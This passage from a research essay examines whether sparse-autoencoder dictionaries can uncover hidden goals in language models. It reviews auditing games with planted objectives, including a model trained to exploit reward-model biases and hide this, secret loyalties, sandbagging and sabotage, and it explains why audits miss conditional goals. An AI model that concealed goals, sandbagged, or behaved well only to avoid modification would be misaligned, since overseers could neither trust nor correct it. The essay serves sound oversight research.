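This cancellation also occurs in real networks, at least for very simple tasks. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues gave a small network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed. Each function gave a yes-or-no answer for every combination of seven binary inputs, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions. With a narrow range of weights, the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. With a wider range, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network usually computed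 one of them. The researchers also trained networks on half of the inputs. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference for simplicity did much worse on the other half.

Training examples can make up for a weak preference for simple functions, because most complex functions don't fit the examples. But they can't rule out every rival goal. If "coins" fits an agent's behaviour, so does "coins, unless X" for every X that never occurred in training. With a million concepts, a single one-concept goal could have hundreds of thousands of two-concept rivals.

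The large number of long goals doesn't make a long goal likely either, as the addition example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* showed.

### Goals about things that have no feature

A goal can concern something that has no entry in the dictionary. For example, a network can have the goal of sending money to a particular account with a 12-digit number without having a feature for that account. It needs concepts for money, accounts and the ten digits, and these are enough for a trillion different goals, one for each possible account number. A ten-character password, with each character chosen from 64, has 2⁶⁰ possibilities, far more than the number of two-concept goals in the table.

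A description can do the same without spelling anything out. "The person who last changed this file" may refer to someone the network has never encountered. This description takes only a few concepts, unlike an account number, so the auditor might find it quickly. But what it refers to can change, as with "whatever the grader rewards".

A complete dictionary of the network's concepts would contain the parts of a goal built from several of them, but an auditor who only searched for suspicious entries could miss the goal. "Money", "account" and the digit 7 look harmless on their own. The number of possible goals also depends on how long a description the network can store or work out, which the length of the dictionary doesn't limit.

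### Concepts newer than the list

Language models can form new representations while reading a prompt, without changing their weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model never saw the grid, but after enough words, its activations for the words formed a similar grid. This happened quite suddenly, shortly before the model became good at predicting which words could come next.

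In another experiment, the researchers put the days of the week in a scrambled order around a ring. The usual order still dominated the model's activations, but the new order appeared in weaker directions. A dictionary trained on ordinary text might have an entry for Monday, but probably not one for Monday's place on this ring.

A representation matters to a goal only if the network can use it to make choices. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use a grid they had worked out from a sequence of words. After the sequence, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the one two places below it on the grid. On a four-by-four grid, open models gave the right answer for a new word only about 40% of the time, even though their activations contained the grid. Some models got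 more than 75% right when the prompt listed the position of every word, which suggests they could follow the rule but made little use of the grid they had worked out.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, had some success but weren't reliable. Those results are from early 2026, and newer models may do better. A reasoning model can also define a new idea in its written reasoning and refer back to it later. This seems a more likely way for a new concept to become part of a goal, and an auditor who can read the reasoning might notice it.

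Long contexts cause another problem for a fixed dictionary. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many independent ways a model's activations varied at each position in a text. The number rose steadily along the text, whereas using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that the number of concepts needed stays about the same. Later activations might just combine more of the model's existing concepts, without any new ones having formed. Even so, a dictionary that always used 50 features per token would leave out more and more of those concepts as a task went on. An agent may be most likely to develop a goal from its context late in a long task, when the dictionary would leave out the most.

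Further training can add concepts too. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) builds on a method for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both versions at once, with a separate decoder for each. If a feature's direction has length d₀ in the old model's decoder and d₁ in the new one's, the ratio

d₀ / (d₀ + d₁)

is close to 1 for features found only in the old model and about 0.5 for features that both share. A feature with lengths of 0.1 and 0.9 would have a ratio of 0.1, which suggests that it is mostly new. Auditors could use this to update their list after each round of training, provided that the crosscoder found the new features.

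A new concept can shorten the description of a goal without making any new goals possible. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that learns to write programs and turns useful parts of its solutions into new building blocks. If a network similarly turned a combination of three concepts into a single concept, it could refer to the combination in 20 bits instead of 68. The network could already have had this goal, but checking every possible 20-bit goal takes 17 minutes, compared with 9 billion years for 68 bits.

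### Are real goals short?

Research on people offers some evidence about how long goals are in practice. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) asked people to invent games in a virtual child's bedroom full of toys, then translated 98 of the games into short programs that could keep score. The programs had 249 components, or about 2.5 each. People often reused the same structures. The five most common of the 126 different structures made up 47.5% of all uses, though half appeared only once.

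But each component can combine several concepts. In one, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk, which involves at least six concepts (throwing, block, rug, desk, staying and breaking). The grammar above has about 2¹⁴⁰ six-concept goals. Although these games could be explained in a few sentences, many would be far too long to find by checking every combination.

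The games also seem to occupy a small part of the space of possible programs. Davidson and colleagues divided that space into 2,000 regions according to features such as throwing and stacking. The games fell into only 47 regions, though 98 games could have filled at most 98. Stronger evidence is that programs sampled at random from the grammar scored much worse on a measure of how closely they resembled human games. Human raters also found the researchers' computer-generated games less human-like when they came from regions without human games. If a network's goals were similar to people's, knowing what goals people tend to have would therefore help an auditor more than knowing the grammar alone.

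The study's design favoured short, clear goals. Participants had to describe their game in writing and explain how to score it. The researchers left out two games as too complex and several others as unclear. They also say it isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal, such as doing well in school, as a program. A goal that a network learned in training wouldn't have to be easy to explain.

Goals may also seem to need more concepts than they do if we confuse them with plans. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that someone who wants to stop being hungry mostly doesn't care what they eat or where. Cooking a meal may take dozens of steps, but the goal needs only one concept, hunger. A network that has broad concepts such as safety or approval could also have goals that need only one concept.

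People also seem to expect others to have short goals. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, showed 33 people the routes of an agent that visited up to three places, and asked how likely various goals were. Their model of these judgements built goals from places using "and", "or" and "then", gave longer expressions a lower starting probability, and assumed that the agent would act efficiently. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a simpler version that kept the preference for short goals but only checked whether the route satisfied each goal.

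In one case, people made a distinction that the simpler version missed. The agent went to A and then to C, which fits both "A and C" and "A then C". The two expressions are equally long, but "A and C" also allows the opposite order. People preferred "A then C" because it made the observed route more likely, and they became more confident when the agent took the same route on a second day. If both orders were equally easy, an agent that only wanted to visit both places would take that route twice only a quarter of the time. The study doesn't show how long people's own goals are, and participants rated only the three goals that the model ranked as most likely.

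Longer goals may often be short goals with extra parts. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, a later study of 394 goals for a ball-launching game, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that more complex goals allowed a wider range of scores. They suggest that people often used the additional parts for bonuses and minor objectives. An auditor who found only the main part of such a goal would predict most of the behaviour correctly. But if someone was hiding the goal, the part that matters could be the extra condition, as with the exception in "Help users, unless nobody can modify me".

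The same study shows that it can be hard to identify a goal even from a very short list. The researchers gave a program the shots that players had taken to demonstrate their goals, along with two to eight candidate goals that always included the right one. The program did much better than chance but was far from perfect. It assumed that players were trying to get the best possible score, but some may have missed or deliberately shown a range of results.

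### Ruling out goals in groups

A complete list would rule out any goal that needs an idea the network can neither represent nor build from others. This could exclude many goals for a narrow network. The maze-solving network almost certainly has nothing from which to build a concept of a company's reputation, so it can't have the goal of protecting one. A large language model has learned from so much human writing that it can probably represent or describe nearly anything a person would think to worry about. For such models, the list is more useful for ordering a search than for excluding goals. With class weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the first 17 minutes of the search would cover half the total weight, and the next 557 years would cover only another quarter.

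Checking goals in groups could be much faster, because many goals predict the same behaviour. Suppose an agent wants one of eight things, and an experimenter lets it choose between two rooms that contain four each. Its choice rules out half the candidates. Two more choices, each dividing the remaining things evenly, identify the goal. In this method, called generalized binary search, each answer removes every hypothesis that predicted a different answer (*Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, 2018). If every test could halve the candidates, 44 tests would be enough for all the two-concept goals and 68 for all the three-concept goals.

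Tests can't always split the candidates so evenly. If a test could put only one thing in one room and had to leave the other empty, it might rule out only one candidate. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a condition that guarantees finding the true hypothesis among N after a number of tests proportional to log N, and also covers cases in which some answers are wrong or the true hypothesis isn't on the list. One test can rule out all million goals of the form "coins, unless X" if the agent ignores a coin when no exception applies. If the agent takes the coin, all million remain, and the experimenter has to start introducing exceptions. At 100 exceptions per test, covering them all would take about 10,000 tests.

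The experimenter also needs a way to handle huge sets of goals without listing them. Researchers who write software that generates programs from examples have the same problem. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes a way to store sets of up to 10⁵⁰ programs, more than the number of goals with up to seven concepts in the grammar above, by storing their parts separately. For example, two lists of a million concepts each can represent all of the roughly one trillion goals of the form "A unless B". The method can also group programs by their output on a given input. It works well when a set has this kind of regular structure. The goals in a simple grammar have it, but an arbitrary collection of weighted mixtures may not.

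*EcoSearch* (2024) describes another common shortcut, in which a search discards a program if a higher-ranked one gives the same outputs on every example. This saves a lot of work when writing software, and some program that fits the examples always survives. But rival goals are the ones that agree on every example so far. If shorter goals rank higher, the shortcut would keep "coins" and discard every "coins, unless X", including any that would matter after deployment. An auditor can treat these goals as one group for a particular test but has to keep all of them until a test separates them.

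Choices between rooms can't distinguish between goals that all lead a network to behave well just to avoid modification. But experimenters could edit the network's beliefs to convince it that nobody would modify it, whatever it did. If it still behaved well, that would be evidence against all of these goals at once, including those built from concepts missing from the dictionary.

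## Searching for a hidden goal with a feature dictionary

A feature dictionary might reveal a hidden goal before the network has acted on it in any obvious way. To test this, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a goal in a language model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can measure how often a search succeeds and which tools help.

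### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges. It makes mistakes, so it can give a high score to an answer that isn't what users want.

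*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model was trained. The first stage used invented documents about a fake Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

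The model also acted on the other five preferences, which it had not been trained on, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of safety research. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to do this. The planted goal therefore seems to work like the description "whatever the grader rewards", so the model could apply anything it had read about reward models.

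Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Two had the training data and a sparse autoencoder, in which they quickly found features related to reward-model bias that led them to the objective. A third team could search the training data but had no autoencoder, and it also succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. So the autoencoder wasn't necessary, and these results don't show that it would have been enough without the training data.

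### What the dictionary added to the training data

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic thought the key to winning was using interpretability tools and searching the training data.

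However, the dictionary helped only if its own training data included the documents about the fake study. With a dictionary trained on other text, the agents failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the first dictionary was just a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. The result fits what we know about rare concepts. Ordinary text hardly ever mentions known biases of reward models, but the invented documents made the concept common enough to get an entry. Someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which documents to include.

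Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a dictionary trained only on general text. To win, an agent had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited documented errors in reward models. The dictionary didn't reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. It showed them features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the concept of reward-model bias that explained those biases.

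Ordinary text search did well. Agents that could search only the pre-training data often tried a phrase like "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning data did worse, because they assumed the problem had started in fine-tuning and mostly searched that data.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, helped agents that had no access to the training data. It consists of two language models. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Some of the descriptions named the Oxford study, but the tool had an advantage because both models started as copies of the audited model and so already contained some information about the study. The results also depended on the layer, with descriptions of a later layer mentioning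 particular biases but not reward models.

These descriptions often get details wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that every score they measured improved early in training, but that long training could lower some of the auditing scores.

Since a sentence can combine concepts freely, this tool could describe a goal that no single dictionary entry matches. But it doesn't give an auditor a list to work through. If a goal never appears in the descriptions, the auditor can't check whether the tool could have described it.

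### Dictionaries compared with simpler methods

One planted goal is a small sample, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created 56 models by planting 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, each with four training methods. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

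With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second language model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any of the four training methods. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest training method to 22.2% for the hardest.

The dictionary clearly helped in one case. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the dictionary and in 8 with it, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. In another case, a model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The dictionary gave the agent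 a useful clue, features about the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't follow it up and kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

Auditors also need a way to choose which features to look at. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, scored each feature by

average strength × log(1/share of text on which it is active)

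With natural logarithms, a feature of strength 2 that is active on a tenth of tokens scores 4.6. A feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 9.2, so the formula gives rare features more weight than common ones. The models tested had secrets, such as the user's gender, that they used in their answers but denied knowing. Feature descriptions helped a small language model guess the secrets, though simple prompting methods worked better. Descriptions from the models before the secrets were added mostly didn't help, so the useful information came from the secrets.

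Cywiński and colleagues also point out that a model can refuse a question about its secret without using the secret. The relevant features would then be inactive when the auditor asked the most direct question. It may be better to look at activations recorded while the model is doing a task that requires the secret.

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise in normal training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the quirk was still much easier to find in some models than in others. An investigator using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 41.1%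 of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Mixing the quirk into a model's normal training also tended to make it harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues got so little useful information from sparse autoencoders that they left them out of their main results.

The tools did no better on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a Gemma model misread what a short function did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked AI agents to predict which such edits would change a model's behaviour. Agents that could read features from a sparse autoencoder did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. Natural language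 autoencoders and activation oracles didn't help either.

### Having a concept and pursuing it

A model needs a concept of deception to follow a novel about betrayal, and also to avoid deceiving people. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for lying, treacherous turns, and hiding one's strength while waiting for an opportunity. They warn against inferring much from the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different.

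It is also not enough for the feature to be active while the model makes a choice. Suppose a model scores plans by how useful they are and adds w points if its deception feature is active. An honest plan scores 5. A deceptive plan scores 7 + w in one situation and 3 + w in another, where deceiving someone is less useful. Three models could have the same feature but different values of w:

| Model | Choice when deception is useful | After removing the feature | Choice when deception is less useful | After removing the feature |
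|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids deception (w = −4) | honest | deceptive | honest | honest |
| Indifferent (w = 0) | deceptive | deceptive | honest | honest |
| Seeks deception (w = 4) | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive | honest |

All three models represent deception equally strongly when they consider the deceptive plan, but the deception feature affects their choices differently. In the first situation, removing the feature makes the well-behaved model deceive and doesn't change what the other two do. Only the second situation reveals the model that seeks deception, because that model accepts a worse plan in order to deceive. A test for a hidden goal therefore needs a choice in which the model must give up something else it values to pursue the goal.

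Karvonen and colleagues also note that researchers often read activations after a model has acted, and that a representation of past deception could be very different from an intention to deceive. The tools also provide little information about causes. When an edit did change a model's behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that claims about causes based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by experiment.

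### Amplifying and removing features

Before running such an experiment, an auditor has to choose a feature, and the most active one may be the wrong choice. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features whose removal most affected the answer, Sacramento, included Kobe Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers, but California ranked only 97th by activity and the Lakers 70th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal mattered most. The ten features with the largest estimated effect on the answer included eight of those ten. An auditor could use the same estimates to find features that affect a choice between two plans.

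Amplifying a feature shows what behaviour it can produce, but not whether the model has a goal of producing that behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for flattery to five times its normal maximum, the model lavishly praised someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". At 20 times the maximum, a feature for hatred and slurs made the model alternate between writing racist text and criticising itself for it. They say that the model might never do this when running normally, and that the experiment may force it to do something its training taught it to resist.

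Removing a feature tests whether the model was relying on it, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. But the model may have relied on the feature only to understand the situation. Suppose an auditor removed the feature for reward-model bias from the model trained to please reward models. If the model stopped adding chocolate to savoury dishes but still wrote recipes and answered other questions competently, that would suggest that the concept had influenced its choices. If it could no longer write a coherent recipe, the experiment would show only that the edit had damaged the model. Removing random features of similar strength would help to distinguish the concept's influence from general damage.

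If nothing changes, the feature may still matter. The maze network had more circuits for tracking cheese than researchers had found, and a language model could likewise represent a concept in several places. The goal might also depend on a condition that the test didn't meet, as "help users, unless nobody can modify me" does. As with the o3 checkpoints, even a clear change wouldn't show whether pleasing graders was the model's ultimate goal.

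### Looking for goals nobody has thought of

A dictionary may not be the best way to test for a goal that an auditor already suspects. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones.

Peng, Movva and colleagues start their argument from tasks in which people choose the concept in advance. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used dictionary features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. The researchers point out that the features come from the activations and so can't contain more information than the activations do. In another evaluation, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than amplifying the concept's feature.

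A dictionary has an advantage when nobody knows which concept to ask about. For example, researchers who have thousands of news headlines and know how many readers each attracted can search a dictionary for features that predict readership. This method has produced more useful hypotheses than several others, including asking a language model for ideas. The researchers can then check each hypothesis without the dictionary by labelling the headlines themselves, which should reveal any misleading feature descriptions.

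An auditor could search for goals in a similar way. They could collect cases in which a model's choices seem slightly worse for users than they should be, and check which features predict them, instead of looking up "power" or "deception". This might reveal a concept that nobody would have thought to test. The strange recipes from the model trained to please reward models were a starting point of this kind.

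But headlines vary in how many readers they attract, and a model with a hidden goal might behave well in every test, leaving no odd choices for a feature to predict. The auditor could look for features that are unexpectedly active during ordinary tasks, but many would be harmless, and the auditor would have no record of bad behaviour to check them against.

The argument also concerns what a dictionary can find, but ruling out goals requires knowing what it can miss. Checking a hypothesis can show that a feature's description is wrong, but not that a feature is missing from the dictionary. Dictionaries gave little benefit to the agents in *AuditBench*, which had to discover unknown concepts, even though this may be what dictionaries do best. Some of the failures came from how the agents used the tool, so better agents might make more of the same clues.

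### What a failed search is worth

Suppose a search finds nothing. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden goal if there was one. If p is the probability of a hidden goal before the search and d is the chance that the search would find it, then, assuming no false alarms, the probability after a failed search is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, p is 10%. A search that finds 45% of hidden goals misses 55 of them. It also finds nothing in the 900 models without one, so 55 of the 955 models in which it finds nothing, or about 5.8%, have a hidden goal. A search that finds 95% misses only five, which leaves 5 in 905, or about 0.6%. Finding nothing provides about 0.9 bits of evidence against a hidden goal with the first search and about 4.3 bits with the second.

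Both percentages are made up, but reaching 95% with a dictionary would be hard. The dictionary has to contain the concept, the concept has to be active in the text the auditor examines, the auditor has to notice it, and further tests have to show that the model pursues it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the previous steps have succeeded, the search succeeds only 41% of the time. For the search to reach 95%, each step would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time. The first step could fall well short of that, since even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many London boroughs.

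Success rates for planted goals may also be too optimistic. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, activation oracles revealed quirks at a rate of 41.1% in directly trained models and 16.3% in models trained by imitation. A failed search would lower the 10% to 6.1% if d were 41.1%, but only to 8.5% if d were 16.3%. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of model a real one resembles can't be sure which rate to use.

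Finding nothing is less reassuring if the search also raises false alarms. If the search that finds 45% of hidden goals also wrongly flagged a fifth of the 900 models without one, it would find nothing in 775 models, and 55 of those (7.1%) would have a hidden goal. If it flagged models with and without hidden goals equally often, finding nothing would leave the probability of a hidden goal at 10%.

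In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looking for models that hid their abilities at first flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two models that were really doing so. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent caught all three planted saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. But the researchers hadn't trained those saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is better evidence about detecting open sabotage than about detecting hidden goals.

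Repeating a search helps less when it tends to miss the same goals each time. Suppose the search finds 80% of hidden goals that refer to common concepts but only 10% of those that refer to rare ones, and the 100 hidden goals are split evenly between the two kinds. The first search finds 45 goals. Of the 55 it misses, 45 refer to rare concepts, and a second search would find few of these. Two failed searches therefore lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 4.5%. If each search instead had an independent 45% chance of finding any hidden goal, two failures would lower it to 3.3%.

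Anthropic's agents may show the same effect. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but pooling the work of many agents succeeded only 42% of the time. Pooling may also have lost some correct findings. After a failed search, an auditor would probably learn more by switching to a method with different weaknesses. In the example, a second method that found half of the remaining goals of each kind would lower the probability from 5.8% to 3.0%.
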